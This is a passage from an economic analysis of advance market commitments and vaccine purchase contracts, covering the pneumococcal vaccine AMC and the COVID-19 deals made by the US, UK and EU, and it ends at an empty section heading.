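Dubois and colleagues calculated that one additional new chemical entity requires $2.5 billion of extra revenue on average. At that rate, five commitments that each added $1 billion in sales would bring two new drugs.

A subsidy on top of the normal price could draw more research than the same amount of ordinary sales. Manufacturing and distribution take up about half of drug revenue, so if one new drug requires $2.5 billion in sales, firms keep roughly $1.25 billion of that to cover research and profit. If the user's payment already covers manufacturing and distribution, a $1 billion subsidy is worth as much to the firm as $2 billion of ordinary sales, and would lead to about 0.8 of a new drug.

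The baby-boom estimates give a wider range. Acemoglu and Linn roughly calculated that $1.5 billion of sales over 15 years brings one more drug, so $1 billion would bring about two-thirds of one. But they applied their elasticity for potential demand directly to revenue. If revenue grows four times as fast as potential demand, as drug use did, one more drug takes about $5.9 billion of sales, and $1 billion brings only about a sixth of one.

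Finkelstein's figures suggest a better return for vaccines. A $1 billion commitment paid out evenly over ten years would draw about $60 million in extra research spending, enough for nearly four vaccine trials. Between a quarter and a third of the extra trials in her data led to approvals, so the result would be about one new vaccine. It would probably be an improved version of an existing vaccine, and one that a firm had already partly developed. Her estimate assumes a permanent rise in revenue, so a ten-year commitment should draw less research.

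These averages may not apply to a neglected disease, where a commitment can multiply the market many times over. Suppose drugs for a disease earn $10 million a year, a new one appears every 20 years, and a donor adds $100 million a year, making the market 11 times as large. With an elasticity of 0.23, new drugs would arrive 1.7 times as often, or about every 12 years, and with an elasticity of 0.5, about every six years. None of these studies covered a change that large, so either estimate could be far off.

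The chance that a trial leads to a product also varies widely. Finkelstein used an average approval rate of 40% for vaccine trials. *Is the price right?*, a 2024 article on drug pricing, gives an average approval rate of less than 10% for potential drugs and a more recent estimate of about 3.5% for cancer drugs. At these rates, ten more vaccine trials might produce four vaccines, while ten more cancer drugs in trials would probably produce none.

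### Research on COVID-19

Expected sales explain only a small part of the research response to COVID-19. Agarwal and Gaule estimated how much research a disease with COVID-19's market would normally attract, based on their elasticity of research with respect to market size. The actual response was 4 to 26 times greater.

Most of this research was additional. The number of clinical trials started worldwide rose 38% in 2020, while trials for other diseases fell by less than 2%, according to a summary by Agarwal. So, at least in an emergency, research on one disease can grow quickly without displacing much research on others.

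The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, suggests several reasons for the response. Researchers had not yet used up the good ideas for a new disease, and no existing drugs competed with new ones. Scientists may also have acted out of altruism or concern for their reputations. Agarwal adds that public institutions and support for early research may matter as much as market size. Governments were also signing purchase contracts and awarding grants in 2020, and the comparison with market size can't separate the effects of the two.

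### From more research to earlier products

In Acemoglu and Linn's model, larger expected profits draw more research, which shortens the wait for a better drug. Any firm can pay for research, and whoever finds a better drug earns the profits until a rival improves on it. Suppose a discovery takes $1 billion of research on average, interest is 5%, and the best drug earns $150 million a year. That is a 15% return, of which 5% covers interest. The other 10% has to make up for the risk of being overtaken, so firms keep adding research until a better drug has a 10% chance of appearing each year, which means an average wait of ten years. If the best drug earned $250 million a year, firms would do more research and the average wait would fall to five years.

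The measured elasticities suggest a smaller gain. If a new drug now appears every ten years, doubling the market would shorten the average wait to five years with an elasticity of 1, to about seven with 0.5, and to eight and a half with 0.23. This estimate assumes that more research makes discovery more likely each year, and it leaves out the years of trials and regulatory review after discovery, which more spending might not shorten.

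None of the studies of market size measured how long a product took from first research to approval. In the baby-boom study, approvals of new active ingredients tracked market size five years later somewhat more closely than current market size, which suggests that firms anticipate demand. Regulators may also approve more profitable drugs faster, which would directly increase speed, but Acemoglu and Linn did not have the data to check.

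Finkelstein considered whether the vaccine policies had only brought forward trials that firms would have run later anyway. The increase in trials lasted until her data ended in 1999, which she took as a sign that the trials were additional. But trials brought forward from after 1999 would look the same in her data. Such trials would count against her claim of new research, but they are what a buyer of speed wants.

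The most direct evidence on speed in this group is Agarwal and Gaule's analysis of 200 COVID-19 vaccine candidates, which the Economics Observatory reports. American candidates reached animal testing and human trials faster than European ones. But the two places differed in public funding, regulation and existing research as well as in purchase contracts, so the gap can't be credited to the contracts alone. The pneumococcal vaccine is a closer test of a purchase commitment, because economists can compare it with a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment.

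## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood poisoning, killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. American regulators had approved a vaccine in 2000, but it covered the strains common in rich countries, and poor countries couldn't afford it.

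In 2007, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the AMC. Gavi launched it in 2009 and closed it at the end of 2020, though the supply contracts run until 2029. The donors wanted to speed up the development of suitable vaccines, increase supply, get countries to adopt the vaccines sooner, and find out whether an AMC works.

### The terms

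Any firm whose vaccine met the specification could bid for a ten-year contract with UNICEF, which buys vaccines on Gavi's behalf. The firm promised to supply a set number of doses each year at no more than $3.50 each. Gavi paid most of this tail price, and the country using the vaccine normally added about 20 cents. The scheme was open to 73 countries below an income limit. To get the vaccine, a country also had to be vaccinating 70% of its children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

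In return, the firm received a share of the $1.5 billion fund. The donors expected the 73 countries to need 200 million doses a year, and each firm's share of the fund equaled its share of that target. A firm that committed to supply 30 million doses a year therefore got 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

The fund paid the firm an extra $3.50 a dose, which raised its income to $7 a dose until the firm's $225 million share of the fund ran out. That share covers about 64 million doses, or 21% of the 300 million the firm would supply over ten years. Averaged over all 300 million, the subsidy is 75 cents a dose. The firm would earn $1.05 billion from the tail price and $225 million from the fund, so most of its income depended on Gavi continuing to buy vaccine for a decade.

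The buyers guaranteed few of those purchases. According to Gavi's web page *1st supply agreements*, which covers all five rounds of contracts, the standard terms committed them to buy 20% of the yearly quantity in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. For the firm in the example, that is 13.5 million doses out of 300 million. The firm carried the risk that countries would not want the rest.

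### Five rounds of contracts

GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) and Pfizer signed the first contracts in March 2010. Their full yearly quantities were not due until 2012 and 2013, but both firms agreed to supply smaller amounts in the meantime, and the first doses went out in 2010.

| Year signed | Supplier | Doses promised a year | Tail price at signing | Share of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | GSK | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
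| 2010 | Pfizer | 30 million | $3.50 | $225 million |
| 2011 | GSK | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| 2011 | Pfizer | 18 million | $3.50 | $135 million |
| 2013 | GSK | 24 million | $3.40 | $180 million |
| 2013 | Pfizer | 26 million | $3.40, then $3.30 from 2014 | $195 million |
| 2018 | Pfizer | 19 million | $2.95 | $142.5 million |
| 2020 | Serum Institute of India | 10 million | $2.00 | $75 million |

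The contracts add up to 175 million doses a year and $1.31 billion of the fund.

Prices came down slowly. In 2013 Pfizer lowered its price on all the doses it still had to deliver, including those under its older contracts. In exchange, Gavi gave a financial guarantee covering 80% of the doses due between 2013 and 2015 and agreed to buy the $7 doses sooner. By 2019 Pfizer charged $2.90 a dose for vaccine in four-dose vials, and GSK had charged $3.05 since 2017. The subsidy gave neither firm a reason to cut its price, because a firm's share of the fund depended only on how many doses it promised.

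The donors had expected competition from a third supplier to do that. In each of the first four rounds, UNICEF ordered less than its forecast of demand to leave money for new suppliers. The Serum Institute, a large Indian manufacturer, entered in 2020, five years later than planned, at a price 43% below the original cap. Usher (2020), in *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*, reported that the donors moved the unspent money to a new COVID-19 fund two days after the Serum Institute signed. GSK and Pfizer had received 94% of the money awarded.

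Holding money back for a third supplier may have delayed vaccinations. Kremer and colleagues think that awarding the whole fund sooner could have produced greater health benefits by the time they wrote, but that the reserved money may have helped to attract the Serum Institute, which also received substantial push funding. Independent evaluators hired by Gavi to review the completed scheme concluded that Gavi had not made clear whether its priority was producing more doses or attracting new products, and that it may have made less progress on both as a result (*Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque*, 2021, French translation).

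### Supply and shortages

The evaluators report that yearly supply to the 73 countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to 150 million in 2017. It reached 161 million in 2019 and fell to 139 million in 2020. Precision Vaccinations (2021), a news site, took the 2020 figure from the scheme's last annual report.

For the first few years there was not enough vaccine. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), compiles figures on the shortage from earlier evaluations. Between 2012 and 2014 supply fell short by up to 29 million doses, 23 countries had to postpone their launches, and an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine. MSF blames the firms for building only enough capacity to meet their contracts, and the forecasts behind those contracts for being too low.

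By contrast, the final evaluators found that Gavi and UNICEF persistently forecast too much demand too soon, so manufacturers paid to store unsold vaccine and stopped trusting the forecasts. Both accounts could be right if demand exceeded supply at first and fell short of the forecasts later. In either case, the share rule rewarded firms only for the quantity UNICEF ordered. UNICEF was also deliberately ordering less than it forecast, so the tenders, rather than the firms, may have caused some of the early shortage.

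### How many children got the vaccine

By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 countries had introduced the vaccine, and more than 215 million children had received it, according to Gavi. Coverage in Gavi-supported countries rose from 37% in 2015 to 49% in 2019, just above the world average of 48%. The GSK and Pfizer vaccines reached these countries about a year after rich ones, instead of the usual 10 to 15 years.

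Coverage has risen since the scheme closed. In 2024, 67% of one-year-olds worldwide had received three doses, according to Stop Pneumonia's *SECURE PCV* (2026). Coverage was 65% in the WHO's African region, 88% in South-East Asia, 53% in the Eastern Mediterranean and 23% in the Western Pacific, which includes China. Only nine low- and middle-income countries use the cheapest vaccine. One reason may be that a country paying Gavi a fixed 20 cents a dose saves nothing by switching to a cheaper product.

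Accounts of the AMC often credit it with saving 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues give that figure as the estimated effect of introducing the vaccine. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine gives a similar number as a forecast of the deaths that wider vaccination would prevent by 2020. Both figures compare outcomes with and without the vaccine, so neither measures the effect of the AMC.

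Suppose a vaccine saves 100,000 lives a year once countries adopt it, and a commitment brings adoption forward by two years. The commitment has saved 200,000 lives, even if the vaccine saves two million over 20 years. If the commitment does not speed up adoption, it has saved none. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual" for the pneumococcal commitment. Without the AMC, they do not know when firms would have finished the vaccines, how much push funding donors would have spent, or what prices Gavi would have paid.

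### What would have happened anyway

The AMC probably did little to speed up research. Two suitable vaccines were already in advanced development when donors chose pneumococcus. An evaluation by the Boston Consulting Group, completed in 2015 and summarised by Gavi, found that the scheme had very little effect on when regulators approved vaccines. The final evaluators found no sign that candidates moved faster after 2010 than before, and the manufacturers they interviewed did not credit the AMC with stimulating research. The 73 countries account for only about 10% of the world pneumococcal vaccine market by value, so sales elsewhere were firms' main incentive to develop one.

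GSK and Pfizer both adapted their vaccines to poor countries by developing four-dose vials, which take up less refrigerator space and cost less per dose. The vials required new formulations, clinical studies and another WHO review. The evaluators credited the scheme with this work, which is the clearest case of the AMC changing what firms developed.

The evidence that the AMC increased capacity is better but still mixed. GSK and Pfizer together spent about $500 million expanding production. The Boston Consulting Group found that the firms had decided to expand further in response to the AMC and its contracts, and judged that the shortages ended sooner than they otherwise would have. The final evaluators agreed that the AMC had increased supply by making firms more confident of demand, but noted that the firms had planned at least part of the investment before the scheme began.

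Countries might have wanted the vaccine even without the AMC, because the disease killed so many children. Gavi had decided to offer it in 2006, before the AMC existed, and Gavi's own money, about $3.3 billion between 2009 and 2020, paid for most of the doses. The WHO had also recommended the vaccine, and separate programmes were helping countries introduce it. According to the final evaluators, few national officials knew much about the AMC, and those they interviewed did not cite its stable long-term prices as a main reason for adopting the vaccine. The evaluators still thought the scheme had probably sped up adoption, mainly through greater supply and Gavi's efforts to promote the vaccine.

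### The comparison with rotavirus

To gauge the AMC's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine for rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Gavi paid for rotavirus vaccine over roughly the same years, but without an AMC. For each vaccine, the researchers divided coverage in the 73 countries by coverage worldwide and followed this ratio from the year the vaccine first came into use, which they put at 2008 for pneumococcus and 2006 for rotavirus. The 73 countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcus. Shortages of rotavirus vaccine were also worse.

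They then calculated how many children would have missed out if the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine. For each year, they multiplied the difference between the two ratios by worldwide pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in the 73 countries. For example, if the ratios were 0.8 for pneumococcus and 0.3 for rotavirus, worldwide coverage was 40% and there were 80 million infants, then 0.5 × 0.4 × 80 million, or 16 million children, would have missed out. The actual figures for the nine years added up to 67 million children. At three doses each and 0.063 years of healthy life saved per dose, that is more than 12 million years.

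The result shows that the rollout was unusually fast, but not why, because differences between the two vaccines other than the AMC could also explain the gap. Pneumococcus kills more children than rotavirus, and Gavi's reputation was at stake in its new scheme, so it may have pressed countries harder.

The final evaluators compared the pneumococcal vaccine with those against Hib, rotavirus and human papillomavirus, and found that the 73 countries adopted it faster than any of the three. This is better evidence than the rotavirus comparison alone, because it makes it unlikely that the gap arose only from an unusually slow rotavirus rollout. But the pneumococcal vaccine might have spread quickly even without the commitment, and comparing it with more vaccines does not rule that out.

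The starting year matters too. Kremer and colleagues count from 2008, but the first pneumococcal vaccine won American approval in 2000. Counting from 2000 would add eight years to the pneumococcal delay, more than the vaccine's whole lead over the rotavirus vaccine. The later start is reasonable for measuring how fast countries adopted a vaccine that suited them, since the 2000 product did not cover the strains common in poor countries. Measuring against the world average also makes the result look somewhat better, because some large countries outside the scheme, such as China, adopted the vaccine slowly and held the average down.

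The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research papers, asked three evaluators to assess this work, and all were broadly positive. Joel Tan, who was asked to check the rotavirus comparison, tried three other diseases and found that coverage with their vaccines was even lower than with rotavirus, so using them instead would have widened the gap. He still suspected that the estimate of health gained was too high on balance, because it relied on an old figure for health gained per dose, and deaths and illness from pneumococcus in poor countries had been falling for two decades before the AMC. Dan Tortorice wanted more empirical work using different counterfactuals. David Manheim thought AMCs would be less useful for new diseases and for products that still need much research.

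Kremer, Snyder and Levin (2023), in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Advance Market Commitments"*, largely agreed and urged caution in interpreting the comparison. They added that the comparison counts only faster adoption after the vaccine became available, so it understates the AMC's value if the AMC also sped up the vaccine's development. But the final evaluators found no evidence that it did.

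Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine is so cost-effective that even a small chance of faster adoption would justify the AMC, but that depends on how much faster. If the commitment caused the entire gap with rotavirus, the $1.31 billion subsidy, plus about $900 million to buy and deliver the extra doses, saved more than 12 million years of healthy life at about $175 each. If it caused only a tenth of the gap, each healthy year cost about $1,100. That would still meet the WHO's standard for a highly cost-effective programme in these countries, about $1,600, but donors could find many better uses for the money. These figures treat the whole subsidy as an extra cost, though some of it probably replaced money that Gavi would otherwise have spent on a higher tail price.

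### The case against the scheme

Critics objected first to the choice of disease. Light argued in 2009 that the scheme was really an advance purchase commitment that did nothing for research on new vaccines and left drug companies' patent monopolies intact. MSF objected that price, not a lack of research, had kept the existing vaccine from poor countries. *Advanced Market Commitments*, Navarro's 2019 literature review, describes a 2012 study in which Jens Plahte interviewed vaccine company executives. He concluded that the AMC had not prompted GSK and Pfizer to develop their vaccines, and that its design did not suit manufacturers in developing countries.

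The evaluations support the critics on research, but they don't settle whether the scheme was a good idea. A commitment for a product in late trials is meant to increase capacity, and supply did increase. The critics' objection does weaken the pilot as evidence that an AMC could produce a malaria vaccine.

Critics also objected to who received the money. MSF argues that the scheme served largely as a subsidy to two multinationals and included no plan to transfer technology to manufacturers in developing countries. An executive at the Serum Institute recalled being "99 per cent sure that most of the money would go to big pharma". Because the scheme paid for early supply, firms with nearly finished products were bound to collect most of the fund. A donor that mainly wanted speed might accept this, but bringing in new competitors as well would require a different design.

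The longest dispute was about price. MSF considers both the $3.50 tail price and the $7 paid for early doses too high, and argues that the designers knew too little about production costs to negotiate well. Light warned in 2011 that Gavi would struggle to fund a tail price that high while most countries paid only about 30 cents a dose. Another critic in Navarro's review argued that UNICEF could have bought the vaccine for less through its ordinary tenders. No one can test this, since Gavi had not bought the vaccine before the AMC. The AMC price was far below the $12 or more a dose that lower-income countries in the Americas paid and the $137 that the American government paid. But that doesn't show that $3.50 was close to the cost of production.

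GSK and Pfizer stood to receive $1.24 billion in subsidy, about two and a half times what they spent on expanding production. That looks generous, especially since they had planned part of the expansion anyway, but the subsidy may also have had to cover interest and the risk of weak demand. Without the firms' production costs, outsiders can't tell how much profit they made at the tail price.

### Was $3.50 too much?

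Kremer and colleagues reply that the right test is the lowest price at which firms would take part, which could be well above production cost. The subsidy might not cover the whole cost of new capacity, and firms might fear that a low price for Gavi would lead richer countries to demand one too. Since the donor can't observe this lowest price, it has to weigh the risk of paying too much against the risk of getting no vaccine.

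To compare the $3.50 price with a $2 price, they assume that a dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life. They add the average subsidy of 75 cents and $1 for delivery to each price, then subtract the 20 cents the country pays. A dose therefore costs the donor $5.05 at the higher price and $3.55 at the lower one.

The 600 million doses contracted in 2010 save 37.8 million years of healthy life. To compare offers, we assume that other health programmes can save a year of healthy life for $500. If the firms accept $2 a dose, the donor saves $900 million, enough to save another 1.8 million years through those programmes. If the firms refuse, the donor can spend the full $3.03 billion on them, but that saves only 6.1 million years, 31.7 million fewer than the vaccine. The lower offer is therefore better only if the chance of refusal is below 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 31.7), or 5.4%.

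The threshold depends on what else the money could buy and how much good each dose does. Kremer and colleagues cite a cost of $83 for each year of healthy life the vaccine saves, but Chen et al. (2024), in *Reevaluating the impact and cost effectiveness*, estimate 851 international dollars, with a range of 510 to 1,530. The two figures are not strictly comparable because international dollars adjust for local prices, which can make costs in poor countries look higher. The last column below repeats the calculation assuming each dose does a tenth as much good.

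| Cost of saving a year of healthy life elsewhere | Highest acceptable risk of refusal, from Kremer and colleagues | The same, if a dose does a tenth as much good |
|---|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% | 22% |
| $1,000 | 2.5% | 55% |
| $500 | 5.4% | Vaccine not worth buying at either price |
| $150 | 25.4% | Vaccine not worth buying at either price |

The $1,638 in the first row is the average income per person in the 73 countries, which the WHO used as its standard for a highly cost-effective programme. Kremer and colleagues say in their main text that at this standard the higher price is better even if the lower one brings only a 4% risk of refusal, though their appendix puts the threshold at 1.5%. But this standard is a poor guide to what Gavi gives up when it overpays, because Gavi could spend the money on other childhood vaccines, many of them cheaper. If those save a year of healthy life for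 $150, Gavi should offer $2 unless the risk of refusal is above about 25%, even with the original estimate of the vaccine's benefits.

Kremer and colleagues also treat a refusal as final, but a donor could come back with a better offer. Suppose a refusal takes up the first two years of a ten-year programme, after which the donor pays $3.50. In the $500 case, the loss then falls from 31.7 million years of healthy life to about 6.3 million, and the threshold rises from 5.4% to about 22%. But firms that expect a second offer have good reason to refuse the first.

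No one knows how likely the firms were to refuse $2 in 2010. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less than $3.50, because both joined even though one likely had much higher costs, and both stayed as prices fell. The Serum Institute's $2 price is limited evidence that the firms would have accepted $2, because its vaccine was somewhat cheaper to make, push funding had paid for part of its development, and it promised only 10 million doses a year.

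The three economists helped design the scheme they are defending, and at least one disclosed a financial relationship that might bear on the research. They published their formula and assumptions, so anyone can change the inputs, and doing so changes the result a great deal. The calculation supports paying somewhat more than the expected minimum, but it does not show that $3.50 was the right amount.

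The same reasoning led them to criticise the countries' 20-cent payment. They calculate that dropping it would have been worthwhile if that raised the number of children vaccinated by 4.8%, even when other programmes could save a year of healthy life for $150. India, with far more children than any other eligible country, did not start using the vaccine until 2017, and then in only five states. If it had reached as many children as it did with the Hib vaccine, the number vaccinated would have risen by 53%, so a 9% chance of bringing India in would have justified making the vaccine free to every country. Nobody has shown that the 20-cent payment kept India out, and the final evaluators describe its decision as complex and specific to the country.

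## COVID-19 purchase contracts in rich countries

In 2020 rich governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses of COVID-19 vaccines before any large trial had shown that one worked. They signed advance purchase agreements with firms they had chosen, and often added substantial push funding.

American regulators authorised their first COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use on 11 December 2020, only nine months after the WHO called the outbreak a pandemic. Purchase contracts were only one possible reason for the speed. According to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, developers largely followed traditional practices but made some adaptations, such as overlapping trial phases. European regulators also reviewed trial data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete file.

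### What the United States paid for

The American government bought its vaccines through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the defence and health departments. It backed six vaccines using three technologies so that it would still have enough doses if some vaccines failed. The table sorts the main 2020 awards by what the money paid for. The figures come from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an audit of the contracts, and Bown's *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (2022).

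| Company | Trials and development | Factories and doses, paid for before authorisation | Paid only on authorisation | Authorised in the US by the end of 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | None | None | $1.95 billion | Yes, December 2020 |
| Moderna | $902 million | $1.28 billion | Up to $300 million | Yes, December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | $911 million | $1 billion | None | Yes, February 2021 |
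| AstraZeneca | $413 million | $1.2 billion | None | No |
| Novavax | $60 million | $1.6 billion | None | No |
| Sanofi and GSK | $31 million | $1.8 billion | None | No |

The columns overlap a little. AstraZeneca's $413 million also paid for some manufacturing, and Sanofi's $1.8 billion helped pay for a late-stage trial. The $60 million Novavax contract, which the US health department (HHS) has published, included 10 million doses.

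Only about $2.25 billion of the roughly $11.4 billion in the table, or a fifth, depended on authorisation. The rest was push funding.

Moderna had never brought a product to market and had no commercial factory. Between April and July 2020 the US government awarded it $955 million for development, trials and extra manufacturing capacity. In August the government ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each and agreed to pay in instalments as Moderna met milestones. Moderna would make the doses during the trials, and the government would own them, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *HHS, DOD contract with Moderna for vaccine candidate* (2020). If regulators had rejected the vaccine, the government could have ended the contract, but it would probably have paid for doses it couldn't use.

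Moderna would earn another $3 a dose, or $300 million, if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021. They did so on 18 December 2020. This was a pull payment for speed, but a blunt one, because the bonus was the same for any authorisation date up to the deadline and nothing was paid after it. Moderna (2020) described the payments as incentives for timely delivery, but GAO reports that they depended on the authorisation date.

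Pfizer's agreement of 21 July 2020 was almost pure pull funding. Under the terms in the U.S. Army Contracting Command's *Technical Direction Letter for Medical CRBN Defense Consortium* (2020), Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech, would run the trials and prepare the factories without American government money. After authorisation, the government would pay $19.50 for each dose delivered, up to 100 million doses, and it would owe nothing if the vaccine failed.

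Pfizer's contract paid a fixed price of $19.50 per dose, with no bonus for early doses, whereas Moderna's had a bonus for early authorisation. Pfizer promised "diligent efforts" to deliver on time, and both sides treated the delivery dates as estimates. Pfizer and BioNTech hoped to have a vaccine ready by 31 October 2020, and would discuss a new schedule with the government if authorisation came later. Contract theory suggests that a fixed price per dose gives a firm only a weak reason to build a bigger plant.

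The government also got less information and control from Pfizer. The other five companies let officials into their factories. They agreed that if they stopped making the vaccine, for example because of bankruptcy, they would license it so another manufacturer could supply the government. Pfizer, which had taken no development money, agreed to neither condition.

### How the United Kingdom and the European Union bought

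The British government set up its vaccine taskforce a month before the US announced Operation Warp Speed and two months before the EU started its own effort. The comparison below draws mainly on the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022).

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of organised buying | 15 May 2020 | 17 April 2020 | 18 June 2020 |
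| Money before approval | Milestone payments to five of six firms | £914 million in down payments under the first five agreements | €2.55 billion in down payments by the end of 2021 |
| Priority over other buyers | Legal power to put government orders first | Clauses in four of the first five agreements | No explicit clause in the eight agreements signed before approval |
| Late delivery | Pfizer's dates were estimates | No penalties in the first five agreements | Most schedules provisional; discounts for lateness in four later contracts |

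The European Commission negotiated for all 27 member states. Between August 2020 and November 2021 it signed 11 contracts with eight manufacturers for up to 4.6 billion doses, at an expected cost of about €71 billion. Eight of the contracts were advance purchase agreements, and the other three covered vaccines that regulators had already approved.

The EU's down payments helped firms pay for development and prepare factories. The payments counted towards the price of the doses if regulators approved the vaccine, but the EU might not get all of the money back if they did not. The down payments were less than 4% of the €71 billion in orders, although much of that was for vaccines already in use. The EU therefore relied more on promises to buy, and less on push funding, than the United States did.

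The UK combined the two approaches. Three of its first five agreements provided for a full or partial refund if the vaccine failed. It also committed £302 million to British manufacturing, mostly to build or reserve capacity. Pharma Focus Asia's *Pfizer and BioNTech Announce Agreement with the United Kingdom* (2020) reports that the terms of a 30-million-dose order, announced the day before the American deal, depended on when the doses were delivered as well as how many. The companies did not disclose the price, so it is unclear how much extra, if anything, the UK paid for early doses.

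EU officials had trouble judging which firms could deliver. Production capacity counted for about 40% of the points in their tenders. All six companies that signed in 2020 got at least half marks on every criterion, and four got full marks for their capacity in the EU. The European Court of Auditors found only a weak correlation between the scores and later deliveries. The Commission set up its manufacturing taskforce in February 2021, after it had signed most of the contracts, whereas the US and the UK looked for production problems from early on.

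### The AstraZeneca dispute

The EU's first contract, signed with AstraZeneca in August 2020, was for 300 million doses, with an option on 100 million more. The company had to make "best reasonable efforts" to deliver. On 4 December it told the Commission that it would miss its target for the first quarter of 2021. It delivered 30 million doses that quarter instead of 120 million.

The EU's contract with AstraZeneca set out no explicit remedy for late delivery. The European Commission sued the company under Belgian law in March 2021, and sued again in April for faster delivery and compensation. In June the Brussels court ruled that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached the contract. The company had given the UK priority by choosing not to use its plants in Oxford and at Halix in the Netherlands for EU orders. The court ordered it to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September or pay €10 for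 each dose it missed.

The ruling came too late to speed up deliveries much. AstraZeneca had fallen 90 million doses short in the first quarter alone, and the court's order covered 50 million doses due almost six months after that quarter ended. On 3 September the Commission and AstraZeneca settled on a more binding delivery schedule that ran until March 2022, and the Commission dropped its claim for compensation. By then, extra deliveries from Pfizer had made up for the shortage.

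A contract with firm dates and penalties would have given the EU more leverage, and sooner, though it might not have produced more vaccine. A penalty can lead a firm to use an idle plant or hire another contractor, but a plant already at full capacity can supply one buyer faster only by supplying another more slowly. Much of the dispute was about which buyer should get the doses from particular plants. Firms that expected penalties might also have promised smaller quantities or later dates, or asked for a higher price.

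Johnson & Johnson also delivered only a third of its contracted doses by the end of June 2021, but it explained its difficulties to the Commission and avoided a lawsuit. The EU's later contracts had stronger delivery terms, and two signed in 2021 included penalties, starting in 2022, to enforce priority for EU orders. But most of the doses under these contracts came from Pfizer and Moderna, which by then had working vaccines and production lines and could accept deadlines more easily because they knew what their factories could produce.

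### What the contracts speeded up

In 2020 several firms converted plants and ordered supplies while the trials were running, although the products might fail. Building capacity this early is the clearest way money could have bought speed.

Merck's experience gives a rough idea of how much time preparing factories early saved. In March 2021 Merck, an American drug company, agreed to convert plants to help make the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The plant that would put the vaccine into vials took seven months to start work, and the plant for the active ingredient produced nothing that year. If Pfizer and Moderna had started preparing their factories in December 2020, a similar delay would have postponed their first large deliveries until July 2021 or later. Their American plants actually supplied 103 million doses by the end of February 2021. The comparison is imprecise because Merck was taking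 over another company's process at a time when supplies were short.

The contracts also gave some buyers priority over others. Under the Defense Production Act, an American law from the Korean War, a company with a priority-rated contract could make its suppliers fill its orders before anyone else's. Catalent, a contract manufacturer, had to break an agreement to package a drug for thyroid eye disease so it could work on vaccines. American priority orders contributed to shortages of vaccine-making supplies in Europe in the first half of 2021. Bown suggests that the law may have made shortages worse, because suppliers could not charge more for priority orders and so had less reason to expand.

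The United States therefore gained some of its speed by disadvantaging other patients and countries. A government benefits as much from an earlier place in the queue as from an extra dose, but the world as a whole benefits only if production increases or happens sooner. Poorer countries had the most to lose from queue-jumping because they had less money to reserve places.

American contracts did little to expand production once the country had enough for itself. The EU's total output passed that of the United States in May 2021, and India's did in June. By the end of the year, European plants had made over 2.5 billion doses, Indian plants 1.6 billion and American plants 1 billion. Bown asks whether the American government could have signed new contracts in early 2021, when it knew which vaccines worked, to build more capacity for the rest of the world.

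### Would Pfizer have gone ahead anyway?

Pfizer started work well before it signed the July agreement. Human trials of the vaccine began in Germany in late April 2020 and in the United States in May. That month, Pfizer also announced that it would spend $150 million to make room in three American plants and one in Belgium, partly by moving production of its existing medicines to contractors. When Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) announced the July deal, Pfizer's chief executive said that the company had begun clinical work and large-scale manufacturing at its own risk.

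Expected sales elsewhere may have been enough to justify this spending. Converting the plants cost $150 million, and a late trial might have cost $450 million, about what the government awarded Moderna and Johnson & Johnson for theirs. The companies hoped to make more than 1.3 billion doses by the end of 2021. If Pfizer expected to clear only $5 per dose without any advance contracts, those doses would bring in $6.5 billion. Spending the combined $600 million would then be worthwhile if the vaccine had more than a 9% chance of success. The true costs were higher, since this leaves out early research and the cost of capital, but the margin for error is large.

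This calculation assumes, however, that Pfizer could count on a reasonable price after it had spent its money. A purchase agreement removes that hold-up problem by fixing the price in advance. Pfizer may also have spent early because it expected contracts, so its early spending doesn't prove that they were irrelevant. The American government had been funding vaccine candidates since February. In Europe, according to the European Court of Auditors, manufacturers expanded capacity largely in response to contracts with the Commission and other customers.

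The agreement's stated purpose was to "significantly accelerate and secure US access" to the vaccine, and a later US contract, published by HHS, describes the July award as one to scale up manufacturing. This wording is weak evidence of an effect, because the government signed the deal under a law for prototype projects, so its lawyers had a reason to present it as a test of manufacturing at scale.

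BioNTech received €475 million from the EU and the German government to expand manufacturing in Europe and pay for late trials. This push funding makes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine a less clear example of a product paid for only by private investors and purchase promises.

Pfizer may have needed help with supplies more than the promise to buy. In July 2020 it refused a priority-rated contract. It later had trouble getting materials, perhaps because the other vaccine makers had priority, and its chief executive asked the government for help in December. Its second American contract, signed on 22 December, included a priority rating, and in February 2021 the government extended the priority to pumps and filtration equipment.

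The July agreement probably did little to speed up Pfizer's first doses, though it reserved a large share for Americans. Moderna's contract is more likely to have sped up delivery, because the company had no commercial factory and had to pay contractors long before it could sell anything. By the end of February 2021 its American supply chain had delivered 55 million doses, slightly more than Pfizer's. Moderna might have raised the money from investors, but a delay of even a few months would have been harmful. Payments along the way helped it most, so its success is better evidence for push funding than for purchase commitments.

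### Vaccines that failed and doses that nobody used

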